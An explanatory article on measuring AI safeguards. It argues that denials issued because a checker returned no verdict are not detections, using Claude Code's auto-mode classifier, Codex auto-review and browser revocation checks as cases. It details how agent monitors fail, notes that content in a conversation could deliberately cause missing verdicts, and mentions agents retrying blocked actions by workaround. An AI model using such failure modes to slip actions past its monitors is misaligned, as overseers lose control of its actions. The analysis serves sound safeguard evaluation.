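# Separating Fail-Closed Denials from Genuine Detections in AI Safeguard Metrics

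## What is a fail-closed denial, and why is it not a detection?

An AI safeguard can stop an AI system's action or output before it takes effect. It has a component that judges each case and code that acts on the judgement. A fail-closed denial is a refusal that the safeguard issues because it received no usable judgement, either because the judging component timed out, could not be reached, or sent an unreadable reply. The refusal may be the right result, but it is not a detection because the safeguard did not base it on a judgement of the action. Counting it as a caught attack credits the safeguard with a detection it did not make.

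### One refused command

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It often works in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and must ask permission to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, can send such a request to a second AI agent instead of a person. The second agent reads a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, decides whether the action should run, and gives its reason.

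Suppose the coding agent asks to upload a file to an outside server, and the reviewing agent does not return a decision within the time limit, so the command does not run.

The reviewing agent here is the *checker*, the component that judges a case. A checker can also be a small classifier, a policy service that compares requests with written rules, or a human approver. The code that held the command back is the *enforcement point*, which lets an action run or stops it based on the checker's answer or the lack of one. A *verdict* is a usable answer on the case being judged, and it can be allow, deny or refer. A *referral* passes the case to a person without allowing or denying it. The upload request received no verdict, so the enforcement point refused it under a setting that somebody had chosen in advance.

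Many checkers also depend on a separate authority. A policy service may read its rules from a separate store, and a checker may need a credential issuer to confirm who is making a request, or a manager to approve anything above a certain risk. If the store is down or the manager is unavailable, the checker can be working correctly and still be unable to decide.

OpenAI's Codex handles explicit denials and timeouts differently. After an explicit denial, it passes the reviewer's reason to the coding agent and instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. An agent that confuses the two may abandon harmless work after a timeout or retry an action that the reviewer denied.

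### How a verdict goes missing

A timeout is only one of many causes. The error guide that Anthropic publishes for its own coding agent, Claude Code, covers a classifier model that reviews actions before they run, and it gives an unusually full picture of how such a check can come back empty:

- The classifier does not answer in time.
- The service is overloaded, returns a server error, or turns the request away because of a rate limit.
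- The connection fails, or the reply breaks off before the result arrives. A proxy between the user and the server can cause this by cutting responses short.
- A credential has expired. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and the agent's automatic mode denied every checked action until the token was renewed.
- The classifier replies, but in a form that the software cannot read.
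- The conversation has grown too long to fit into the classifier's request.
- A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's own request because of something earlier in the conversation.
- A user's script changes the command after the review, so that the verdict covers a different command from the one about to run.

Each of these produces a *no-verdict case*, meaning a case that was sent for checking but received no usable judgement. An overload usually clears by the next attempt, but an overlong conversation stays too long until someone shortens it, and the safety filter will refuse the same content every time. The last two causes also depend on what the conversation contains, so missing verdicts need not be randomly distributed across cases, and someone who can influence what an agent reads could in principle cause them deliberately.

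The refused request is the easiest denial to mistake for a detection, because earlier content in the conversation did trigger a safety filter. Claude Code denies the pending action, but tells the agent that this "isn't a judgment that the action is unsafe".

### Failing closed and the principle of fail-safe defaults

A safeguard is *fail-closed* if it denies a request when it has no verdict, and *fail-open* if it allows the request. When a fail-closed safeguard denies a request because it has no verdict, the denial is a *default denial*. Engineers also use the older word "fail-safe", which can mean either fail-open or fail-closed. For example, in a fire, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out, while a fail-secure door stays locked to keep intruders out.

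In computer security, the preference for denial goes back at least to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of these, fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access until a rule grants it. They argued mostly from human error. Designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer if access is denied by default. A faulty permission rule also tends to refuse people who should get in, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty exclusion rule tends to let in people who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the literature on safe and secure defaults, found that engineers have adopted the idea in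 numerous contexts and that publications on it have multiplied since the mid-2010s, partly because of insecure internet-connected devices.

A fail-closed denial is a refusal made because the system could not run its check. If a file's access list names three people and a fourth asks for the file, the system reads the list, doesn't find the name and refuses. That refusal is a verdict, because the check ran and the rule gave a definite answer. If the server that holds the list is down, the system refuses the fourth person again, but it also refuses the three people on the list. The refusals look alike from outside, but during the outage the system never checked the list.

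Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, a missing permission should mean refusal. This lends some support to refusing during an outage, since nobody has shown a permission then either, but the refusal is still not a finding about the person who asked. Their point about quick discovery also assumes that somebody treats unexpected refusals as a symptom of a fault. If a dashboard counts every refusal as a blocked attack, a broken checker appears to be blocking many attacks.

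### Why browsers chose to fail open

For years web browsers did the opposite, for defensible reasons. A secure website presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to the site's name. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocations by querying the authority's server in real time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser was the enforcement point, but its decision depended on a server that might not respond.

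Browser engineers call fail-closed "hard fail" and fail-open "soft fail". Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, which predates the browser's current system, argues for hard fail wherever possible. But it says that Firefox by default ignored the revocation check and allowed the connection if no valid response came within two seconds, or ten for a stricter class of certificates. Users could switch to hard fail in the settings. Even by default, Firefox stopped the connection with an error if the server replied "unknown" or "try later".

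Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, gave reasons on his blog, ImperialViolet, for not failing closed when a revocation check gets no response. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) describes hotel and airport networks whose login pages often require a secure connection while the network blocks access to everything else, including the revocation server. A browser that required a response from that server could not get past the login page. Certificate authorities also have outages, and Langley considered it bad engineering to make them a single point of failure. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if every browser failed closed, attackers could take down many websites by disabling one revocation service, which would make that service a target.

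Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) reported that about 15% of live revocation checks timed out, and that even successful ones caused a delay of about 350 milliseconds. At that rate, a fail-closed browser would have blocked roughly one in seven of the connections it checked, and nearly all of the certificates involved were presumably valid.

Failing open still had a serious defect. To exploit a revoked certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic, and can then usually block the revocation check too, so the browser accepts the certificate. Langley compared such a check to a seat-belt that works nearly all the time but snaps in a crash. Ristić (2025) came to much the same view a decade later in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, concluding that live checks were not making anyone more secure.

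Langley did allow an exception. When a signed program arrives by email, the recipient's computer can check whether the certificate behind the signature is still good. An attacker can email a malicious program without controlling the victim's network, but blocking the check is much harder than sending an email, so even a fail-open check makes the attack more difficult. How much protection a fail-open check gives depends on whether the attacker can stop it from returning a verdict.

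Browser makers eventually removed most of the problem by replacing live revocation checks with local ones. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a system in which Firefox keeps a compressed list of revoked certificates on the user's machine and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla switched it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to end live checks for ordinary, domain-validated certificates in Firefox 142. In August, Aas (2025) announced in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt had turned off its live service, mainly because the queries revealed which sites people visited. A local list can be some hours out of date, but that is a smaller risk than getting no verdict because a live check timed out.

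### Choosing a default

The case for failing closed is strongest where a wrongly allowed action does lasting damage, or where an adversary can cause the checker's outage. A delayed command can run later, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover. When a server reviews Claude Code's actions and returns no verdict on one, Anthropic has the software deny that action instead of running it unreviewed. The drawback is that the checker becomes a single point of failure for everything that depends on it. Refusals can also do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder counted the unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information.

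Failing open makes more sense where nearly all cases are harmless, where another layer of protection backs up the check, or where the interruption is itself dangerous. Anyone who can disable the check can then get through unchecked, and the designer has to judge how likely that is.

The software can also ask a person. When a conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier requests, an interactive session falls back to an ordinary permission prompt, and the user may make the decision that the model could not. In an unattended session nobody is there to answer, so the software still needs a default.

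None of these choices affects how well the checker distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. A team can switch a safeguard from fail-open to fail-closed by changing one setting, which may substantially change the number of refusals without changing the checker's accuracy.

### Measuring refusals and measuring judgement

The usual metrics for a safeguard differ in their numerators and denominators. A verdict *flags* a case when it identifies it as harmful.

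| Rate | What it counts | Divided by | Effect of one more default denial in place of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Denials of every cause | All cases | Rises, unless the verdict would also have been a denial |
| Verdict coverage | Cases on which the checker returned a verdict | All cases | Falls |
| Detection rate among checked cases | Harmful cases that a verdict flagged | Harmful cases that received a verdict | The case drops out of both counts |
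| Detection yield | Harmful cases that a verdict flagged | All harmful cases, checked or not | Falls if the verdict would have flagged a harmful case |
| False-positive rate | Harmless cases that a verdict flagged | Harmless cases that received a verdict | The case drops out of both counts |

The block rate measures what the enforcement point did. It is a good measure of the burden a safeguard places on users, but a poor measure of the safeguard's ability to detect. If the checker is permanently offline, a fail-closed safeguard has a block rate of 100%, but its detection yield is zero and its detection rate among checked cases is undefined, because no cases were checked.

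If a timeout stops a harmless command, the user loses as much time as if the checker had wrongly flagged it. But the refusal is not a false positive, because the checker did not misjudge the command. It belongs in a count of outages or interrupted work.

*Prevention* means that the harmful effect did not occur, whatever the reason. *Detection* means that a verdict correctly identified a harmful case as harmful. Either can happen without the other. A monitor that recognises the theft of a password file only after the file has gone has detected the theft but not prevented it. A default denial can prevent harm, but it cannot be a detection, because it does not depend on what the request contains. If the file in the refused upload held customers' passwords, the timeout kept them on the machine, at least until the agent asked again, but it would have stopped the upload of a company logo in the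 same way.

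## How much can outages inflate a reported catch rate?

When operators count default denials as catches, how much an outage adds to the catch rate depends on how often the checker returns no verdict and how often it misses attacks when it does return one. The outage also blocks harmless cases, often many more of them than attacks, but a test that contains only attacks does not show this.

### One thousand attacks

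Suppose a team sends 1,000 attacks through a fail-closed safeguard. The checker returns no verdict on 200 of them, so the enforcement point denies all 200. Of the other 800, the checker flags 560 and allows 240. The safeguard has stopped 760 attacks, so the team reports a catch rate of 76%. But the 560 attacks the checker flagged are only 70% of the 800 it judged (the detection rate among checked cases) and 56% of all 1,000 (the detection yield).

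To put this in general terms, let *r* be the detection rate among checked cases and *u* the no-verdict share, which is one minus the verdict coverage. A share 1 − *u* of the attacks receives a verdict, and the checker flags a fraction *r* of those, which gives the detection yield, (1 − *u*)*r*. The enforcement point denies the remaining share *u* by default. The reported figure adds the two:

reported catch rate = (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*

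The reported catch rate exceeds *r* by *u*(1 − *r*), which in the example is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. It exceeds the detection yield by *u*, or 20 percentage points.

A working checker might have flagged none of the 200 missing attacks or all of them, so its rate over the full 1,000 could have been anything from 56% to 76%. Counting default denials as catches means assuming the checker would have caught every attack it never judged. Subtracting *u* from the reported rate and dividing by 1 − *u* recovers the checker's rate on the attacks it judged. Here, that is (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 70%.

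No-verdict shares of this size do occur. In Firefox, 15% of live certificate checks timed out, and the same share would raise a fail-closed checker's reported catch rate from 70% to 74.5%. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied how often paired AI agents fail together, and planned 2,000 runs with each of two extra models. They lost 5% of the runs with one model, almost all to rate limits, and 68% with the other, almost all because it returned empty replies under the study's fixed settings. These models were the agents being tested, not checkers, but a fail-closed checker with *r* = 70% and a no-verdict share of 68% would show a catch rate of about 90%.

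### Weak checkers gain most

An outage can add to the catch rate only by stopping attacks that the checker would otherwise have missed. A poor checker misses more, so it has more to gain. With a no-verdict share of 20%, the formula gives:

| Detection rate among checked cases | Reported catch rate | Added by the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| 40% | 52% | 12 points |
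| 0% | 20% | 20 points |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports both a low and a high catch rate for the same commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). If a checker with the testers' catch rate failed closed on 20% of commands because of outages, it would report a catch rate of 31%, more than twice its real rate.

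Outages would distort the classifier's own figure much less. Anthropic does not say how many commands, if any, received no verdict. Even if 53 of the 937 blocks were default denials, the classifier would still have flagged 884 of the 1,000 commands, or 88.4%.

### A worse checker can rank higher

An outage can reverse a comparison between two checkers because weaker checkers gain more from outages. Suppose one checker has a detection rate of 80% and no outages, while a second has a detection rate of 70% and returns no verdict on 40% of cases. The first reports a catch rate of 80%, and the second reports 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4, or 82%. Yet out of 1,000 attacks, the first flags 800 and the second flags only 420. The second checker reports the higher rate whenever it returns no verdict on more than one third of cases (the 10-point difference in detection rates divided by the second checker's 30% miss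 rate).

The treatment of missing verdicts has changed a published ranking, although there the question was whether to count them against the checker. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four language models judge recorded agent behaviour against a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and measured how many verdicts flipped. Gemini-3-Flash often sent replies that the software could not parse. With those cases excluded, rewording flipped 7.6% of its verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the identical prompt was rerun. Counting each one as a flip raises the figure to 26.6%. Gemini-3-Flash's overall score in the study, where higher is better, is 0.41 under the first rule and 0.03 under the second. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28, so the rule determines which of the two ranks last.

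Counting rules can change a reported rate even when the safeguard returns every verdict. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence, which can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. For the same run, the false-positive rate is 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if only denials do.

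### What the outage does to harmless traffic

Now add 10,000 harmless cases to the worked example. The checker wrongly flags 2% of the harmless cases it judges, and the outage again removes 20% of the verdicts. The enforcement point denies 2,000 cases by default, and the checker flags 160 of the other 8,000. That makes 2,160 denials, or 21.6% of the harmless traffic. With *f* for the false-positive rate, the formula has the same shape as before:

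harmless cases blocked = (1 − *u*)*f* + *u*

The outage raises the share of harmless cases blocked by *u*(1 − *f*), which is nearly *u* when *f* is small. The outage that raised the catch rate by 6 points raised this share by 19.6 points.

The outage raises the reported catch rate but shrinks the gap between the block rates for attacks and harmless cases. With no outage, the safeguard blocks 70% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases, a gap of 68 points. With the 20% outage, it blocks 76% and 21.6%, a gap of 54.4 points. Subtracting the harmless-case formula from the attack formula cancels the separate *u* and leaves (1 − *u*)(*r* − *f*), so a 20% outage removes a fifth of the gap however good the checker is.

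Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, call this gap "discrimination". They gave two text-only guardrails harmful requests drawn as images, which the guardrails could not read. Neither guardrail blocked any of the 100 harmful requests or any of 200 harmless ones, so the gap was zero. A fail-closed safeguard whose checker is permanently offline also has a gap of zero, because it blocks 100% of both harmful and harmless requests.

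The checker's false-positive rate is still 2%, and reporting it as 21.6% would be an error. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found a similar error in a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. When a harmless task failed because a file was missing or the model could not use its tools, the benchmark counted the failure as a false rejection by the defence. Rescoring the same runs lowered the false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. One sign of this error was that the benchmark reported many false rejections even with no defence installed.

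### Why a test made only of attacks hides the problem

When every test case is an attack, every denial counts as correct, whether the safeguard detected the attack or denied it because its checker was down. A reported catch rate of 76% could come from a checker that judged every attack and flagged 76% of them, or from one that was down for 76% of the attacks and flagged none of the rest. Testing on harmless cases separates the two, because a safeguard with the second checker would also block at least 76% of those if the outage affected them equally.

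*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks on agents, because it measures how often attacks succeed but not whether the agent can still do useful work. *CT0* (2026) shows how much the second measure can add, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes both attacks and harmless tasks. With no guard, attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 episodes and the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks. One guard cut the successful attacks to 4, but also cut the completed tasks to 13. Another cut the attacks to 2 and left 22 tasks completed. The attack results alone make the two guards look almost equal. The experiment was not about outages, but a test without harmless tasks would hide the work lost to outages in the same way.

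Results on harmless cases can also put an upper bound on the inflation. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that stops prompts containing secrets or other sensitive material before they reach a coding agent. The filter blocks a prompt after any timeout, service error or unreadable reply, and the reported "effective block rate" of 96.5% (355 of 368 sensitive prompts) does not separate those blocks from real detections. But the filter blocked only 17 of the 559 harmless prompts in the same test, so at most 3% of the harmless prompts can have been denied by default. If sensitive prompts were denied by default at a similar rate, the filter still detected more than 96% of the sensitive prompts it checked.

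A short outage may be visible only in the harmless traffic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its user's wishes, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If 1% of cases received no verdict and were denied by default, the reported catch rate would rise from 83.0% to 83.2%, a change too small to detect in a sample of 52. Denials of harmless actions would rise from 40 in every 10,000 to about 140, including 100 default denials.

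All of these calculations use one value of *u* for both kinds of case, an assumption that does not always hold. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that models asked to screen biological sequences for hazards sometimes refuse. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. If a safeguard denied by default whenever Opus 4.8 refused, those refusals alone would produce a 53-point gap between the denial rates for the two groups. Where the shares differ like this, each formula needs its own *u*.

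### How many of the denials were correct

A denial log mixes attacks with harmless cases, so an operator will want to know how many of the denials were justified. In the worked example, 760 of the safeguard's 2,920 denials (26%) stopped attacks. Of the 720 denials based on a verdict, 560 (78%) stopped attacks. The outage did not change this second percentage. With every verdict present, 700 of 900 denials (78%) would have been correct.

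The other 2,200 denials were default denials, and 200 of them (9%) stopped attacks. Attacks also made up 9% of all traffic, so the default denials stopped no more attacks than denying the same number of requests at random.

These percentages depend heavily on how common attacks are. With 100 attacks instead of 1,000 among the same harmless traffic, 26% of the verdict-based denials would be correct, compared with 3% of all denials.

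Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a classifier denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". An outage in a fail-closed system would also raise that figure, though these denials may well have been sound.

### When unchecked attacks count as misses

If the safeguard in the example fails open instead, the 200 unjudged attacks go through along with the 240 that the checker allowed, and the safeguard stops 560. A team that counts the other 440 as misses by the checker will report a detection rate of 56%, although the checker flagged 70% of the attacks it judged. The outage now lowers the reported rate by *ur*, or 14 points, and this error is larger for better checkers. A checker with a detection rate of 95% would have a reported rate of 76%, the same as the 70% checker had when the safeguard failed closed.

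The 56% is correct as a detection yield, and the 440 missed attacks are real failures for anyone relying on the safeguard. But preventing 200 of them requires a more reliable service, and a better classifier would help with only the other 240. The false-positive rate looks lower than it should. The fail-open safeguard denies 160 of the 10,000 harmless cases, or 1.6%, although the checker wrongly flags 2% of those it judges.

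Some tools that search software for security flaws have a related fault. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that ai-sast, a scanner from the carmaker Rivian, treats code as safe whenever the model's reply does not begin with "TRUE". Another tool, iris, turns an unreadable reply into an empty result. Code that the model failed to assess then looks the same as code that it found clean.

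Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid both errors by giving such cases a third status, "unevaluated", and leaving them out of the denominator. The remaining cases may still be unrepresentative. They suspected that the model with 68% of its runs missing would have failed many of those runs anyway, and treated its results as only an indication of direction.

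## What do deployed AI safeguards do when no verdict arrives?

Claude Code denies most actions on which its classifier returns no verdict. It now records and counts many of those denials separately from real blocks, but until August 2026 it mixed some of them with real blocks. Claude Code is a useful main example because Anthropic documents this behaviour in enough detail to follow case by case. OpenAI and Microsoft document less about their own products.

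In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a classifier makes most of the decisions that users would otherwise make through permission prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Actions that skip the classifier are not no-verdict cases, because they were never sent for review. The agent can therefore keep reading and editing its project during a classifier outage, while most shell commands and network requests wait.

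Claude Code can review actions by sending separate requests to a classifier model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, or by asking the server to check them as part of the session's ordinary model requests. Server-side review became the default in version 2.1.278, on September 19, 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page of notes on a personal website. The two routes fail in different ways and have different limits on repeated failures.

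### When the classifier blocks an action

If the classifier judges an action unsafe, Claude Code blocks it and gives the agent the reason. In most sessions the reason is only the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Claude Code also notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent denials, where the user can approve a retry.

Each block also counts toward two limits, which users cannot change. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. The total carries on through the session until it reaches 20. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, so it makes sense to hand the decision to someone who has it.

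### When the classifier's own request fails

If the classifier model is unavailable, the action does not run. The agent receives a message that names the model and advises it to wait a moment and try again, which it usually does without the user's help. Since version 2.1.229, the message also gives the cause, such as a rate limit or a timeout, when Claude Code can identify it. In an interactive session, the user sees a dim line under the command that reads "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer". Before version 2.1.296, the full message appeared there as a red error.

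The message's description of the model as "temporarily unavailable" is sometimes wrong. Anthropic notes that the same message appears on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude models, when the customer's account has no permission to call the classifier. Without a working classifier, the safeguard fails closed on every retry until somebody grants access.

An unreadable reply from the classifier also stops the action. According to Anthropic's error guide, the agent then receives a message that begins "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". A second attempt usually succeeds. The user gets no notification, and Anthropic's configuration guide says Claude Code omits these denials from the list of recent denials. Counting blocks from that list therefore correctly excludes them, but searching session transcripts for "blocking" includes them, because the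 message contains that word even though the classifier gave no usable answer.

When a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, the agent sees the same opening words, followed by a note that the action itself did not cause the refusal. Claude Code tells the agent to continue with other tasks instead of retrying. Claude Code again sends no notification and adds no entry to the list. These refusals do not count toward the thresholds of three and 20 blocks.

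Anthropic states that exemption only for refused requests. It does not document whether a timeout or an unreadable reply changes the block counters. This matters because an outage tends to affect consecutive actions. If timeouts count, three in a row would pause auto mode just as three real blocks would, and an observer could not tell from the pause alone which had happened.

Claude Code handles a conversation that has grown too long for the classifier differently, because it may be able to fix the cause. It denies the action, tells the agent that the action "was not reviewed and did not run", and tries to compact (shorten) the conversation. If it can't, it falls back to a permission prompt. An unattended session usually can't show one, so the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. If a background subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a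 job) made the request, it gets an error result. Anthropic does not say whether any of these denials change the block counters.

An older edition of Anthropic's *Error reference* describes earlier versions in which an overlong conversation aborted the whole unattended run, because the transcript only grows and a retry could not succeed. Continuing is probably better for the user, who may still get useful work from the run. It is less convenient for an evaluator, because an aborted run is hard to miss, while a default denial inside a completed run looks much like a block unless somebody reads the message.

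### When the server returns no verdict

Under server-side review, the results should arrive with the model's response. Claude Code denies the action if the results are cut off or unreadable. On a direct connection to Anthropic's service, it also denies the action if the server's check fails.

The denial message to the agent states that the classifier "gave no verdict", includes the cause in parentheses if known, and indicates whether one retry could help. Claude Code waits before issuing some of these denials to delay the agent's next attempt. The user can watch a countdown during the wait and read the denial in the transcript afterwards.

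Claude Code has a separate limit for these failures. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn and shows the user a message that begins "Auto mode is unavailable". An unattended run ends with an execution error. A subagent stops early, and the main agent receives any output the subagent had produced, with a note that auto mode stopped it. The count resets when the user sends another message.

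The limit counts responses, and one response can request several actions. Ten responses with three commands each would put 30 default denials in a log but add only ten to the counter. The counter also omits some denials, including those that Claude Code issues because a user's script changed the command after the review. An analyst therefore can't use the counter to determine how many actions went unchecked.

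Anthropic added the ten-response limit in version 2.1.280. Before that, Claude Code immediately denied every action from an unreviewed response and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep receiving default denials until the outage ended. With the limit, a long outage produces fewer denials and a clear message that the check is down. The block rate therefore falls even though the checker is no more available than before.

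Claude Code treats a server that does not offer the review differently from one that fails to complete it. If a response finishes normally without review results, or the server reports that it does not review the session, Claude Code switches to its own classifier requests. A response that is cut short leads to a denial. Many companies route their traffic through a gateway, an intermediate server they control, which can cause either outcome by stripping out the review results or cutting the response short.

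### What changed in version 2.1.225

Until version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted a refusal of the classifier's own request toward the pause thresholds and gave the agent the same rejection message as for a genuine block. Anthropic's changelog dates that version to August 8, 2026, and NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.225*, a copy of the release notes, lists the correction as a bug fix.

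Suppose a user pastes a passage about malware that triggers the separate safety filter. The agent then asks to run the project's tests, install a package the project already lists, and push a branch. For each action, Claude Code sends the conversation and the action to the classifier, and the filter refuses the classifier request. Under the old rule, these refusals counted as three consecutive blocks, so auto mode paused. The transcript showed three rejection messages that looked like findings against the agent, although the classifier had not judged any of the actions.

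Refusals were especially likely to reach the threshold because they recur for as long as the passage stays in the conversation. They could also combine with real blocks, so two blocks and one refusal paused auto mode. Every refusal also counted toward the session's total of 20. The release notes give no figure for how often this happened, so the size of the error is unknown.

The shared message also misdirected the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when auto mode launched, explains that a block redirects the agent to a different approach. This makes sense after a real block, because a safer command may pass. After a refusal, no rewritten command can pass while the offending text remains in the conversation. An agent that followed the message would have kept rewriting harmless commands, and each attempt would have moved the counters again. The corrected message tells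 the agent to move on. The agent can still read files and edit most of its project, because those actions skip the classifier.

After the fix, Claude Code still denies an action when the filter refuses the classifier's request, so the fix did not directly change the block rate or verdict coverage. But a chart of blocks built from the counters or the rejection messages would have shown a drop after August 8, even though the classifier's ability to recognise harmful actions had not changed. That drop would not be evidence of weaker detection or better-behaved agents.

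The change also made it harder for users to approve a refused action. Under the old rule, three refusals in a row in an interactive session brought up a permission prompt. The prompt gave the wrong reason for asking, but the user could approve the action there. Refusals no longer lead to that prompt. A user who wants the action to run now has to switch permission modes or start a new conversation without the triggering text, and may not realise this for some time because refusals cause no notification.

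The change also affects how to interpret the payroll company Gusto's figure that about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says the figure comes from Gusto's own analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. In transcripts from before the fix, a search for the rejection message would have counted refusals as blocks, though such refusals may have been rare.

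Some software faults have disabled the check for whole groups of users, whereas a refusal affects one conversation. Expired login tokens, for example, once made auto mode deny every checked action. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026) describes another fault that made auto mode fail on all tool calls for users who connected directly to Anthropic's service and had switched off an attribution header in their requests. Those users would have been unable to use auto mode until they upgraded to version 2.1.229. Faults this complete are easy to notice, but denials caused by an intermittent fault are more likely to be included in a count of blocked actions.

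### Where Claude Code lets unreviewed work through

Claude Code fails open in at least one place. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report, but Claude Code delivers the report regardless of the result. Withholding it would not undo the subagent's actions, which have already run, each after its own review where one applied.

A subagent's report arrives with a security warning if the classifier flags the work, or with a note advising the main agent to verify the work before acting on it if the classifier is unavailable. According to Anthropic's guide, a security warning also appears when a separate safety check refuses the review. Refusals and findings therefore still get the same kind of label here, a confusion that version 2.1.225 removed for ordinary actions. A team that counts security warnings on subagent reports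 as detections would include some cases where no review took place.

### Denials when there is nobody to ask

An action can also fail to get a decision because the software is set up to run without a person. Claude Code's dontAsk mode, which is for automated build pipelines and other restricted settings, denies nearly every action that would otherwise bring up a permission prompt, although a user's own script or add-on can still approve some of them. It even denies actions that the user has written a rule to be asked about, because nobody is there to answer. Refusing is a reasonable way to run an unattended system, but no checker has found anything wrong with these actions.

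Scripted runs started with the command "claude -p" raise the same problem. Since version 2.1.302, they start in Manual mode unless the user chooses another mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval if no rule, script or other mechanism grants it. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode, where a classifier reviewed their actions. Upgrading can therefore change the number of denials the same script produces.

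An evaluator who forgets to select auto mode when testing attacks in an unattended run may see every dangerous command denied and credit the classifier, even though it reviewed none of them. As with an outage, adding harmless commands to the test would expose the mistake.

In auto mode, an unattended run, unlike an interactive one, usually has no prompt to fall back to when repeated blocks reach a threshold. Claude Code denies the action and lets the agent keep working, so a single agent that keeps trying can add many blocks to the record. But ten server responses without a verdict end the run.

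Claude Code also discards a verdict that does arrive if the user switched permission modes while the check was pending and the new mode would not have requested it. It then asks the user for approval or, in dontAsk mode, denies the action. The discarded verdict might have been an allow, so the denial is not evidence that the classifier flagged the action.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft handle a missing verdict

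Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials. OpenAI does not explicitly document that a timed-out action stays blocked, but it describes approval as the condition for execution to continue, which implies that auto-review fails closed. OpenAI found that, in its internal use, Codex went on to reach an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Unlike a denial, a timeout gives the agent no reasons to work from, so simply asking again may be a useful response.

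Codex also has a circuit breaker that interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, but OpenAI does not say whether a timeout has that effect. If it does, an unreliable reviewer would weaken the three-denial limit. For example, if a reviewer repeatedly denied two requests and then timed out on the next, the agent would never reach three denials in a row, and the breaker would trip only at the tenth denial, on the fourteenth request. If the reviewer had denied the third request instead of timing out, the breaker would have tripped then.

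If timeouts reset a counter of denials, the agent would look better behaved than it was. Claude Code once counted refusals as blocks, which made the agent look worse than it was. A denial counter records the checker's judgements only if missing verdicts neither increase nor reset it.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, runs a content filter alongside the model. Microsoft tells developers that when the filter identifies harmful content, the application receives either an error on the whole call or a response whose finish reason is "content_filter". It also advises them to check the filter's result for an error object. That advice makes sense only if a response can reach the application after the filter has failed. On that reading, the service fails open, and developers have to decide in their own code whether to show the unfiltered text.

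In Azure, therefore, an error on the whole call may be a detection, while an error inside the filter's result means that the filter produced no usable verdict. Calls to a hosted model also fail for ordinary reasons such as rate limits and network faults, so an application that counts every failed call as blocked content will record outages as detections. An application that checks only the finish reason will record unfiltered responses as clean.

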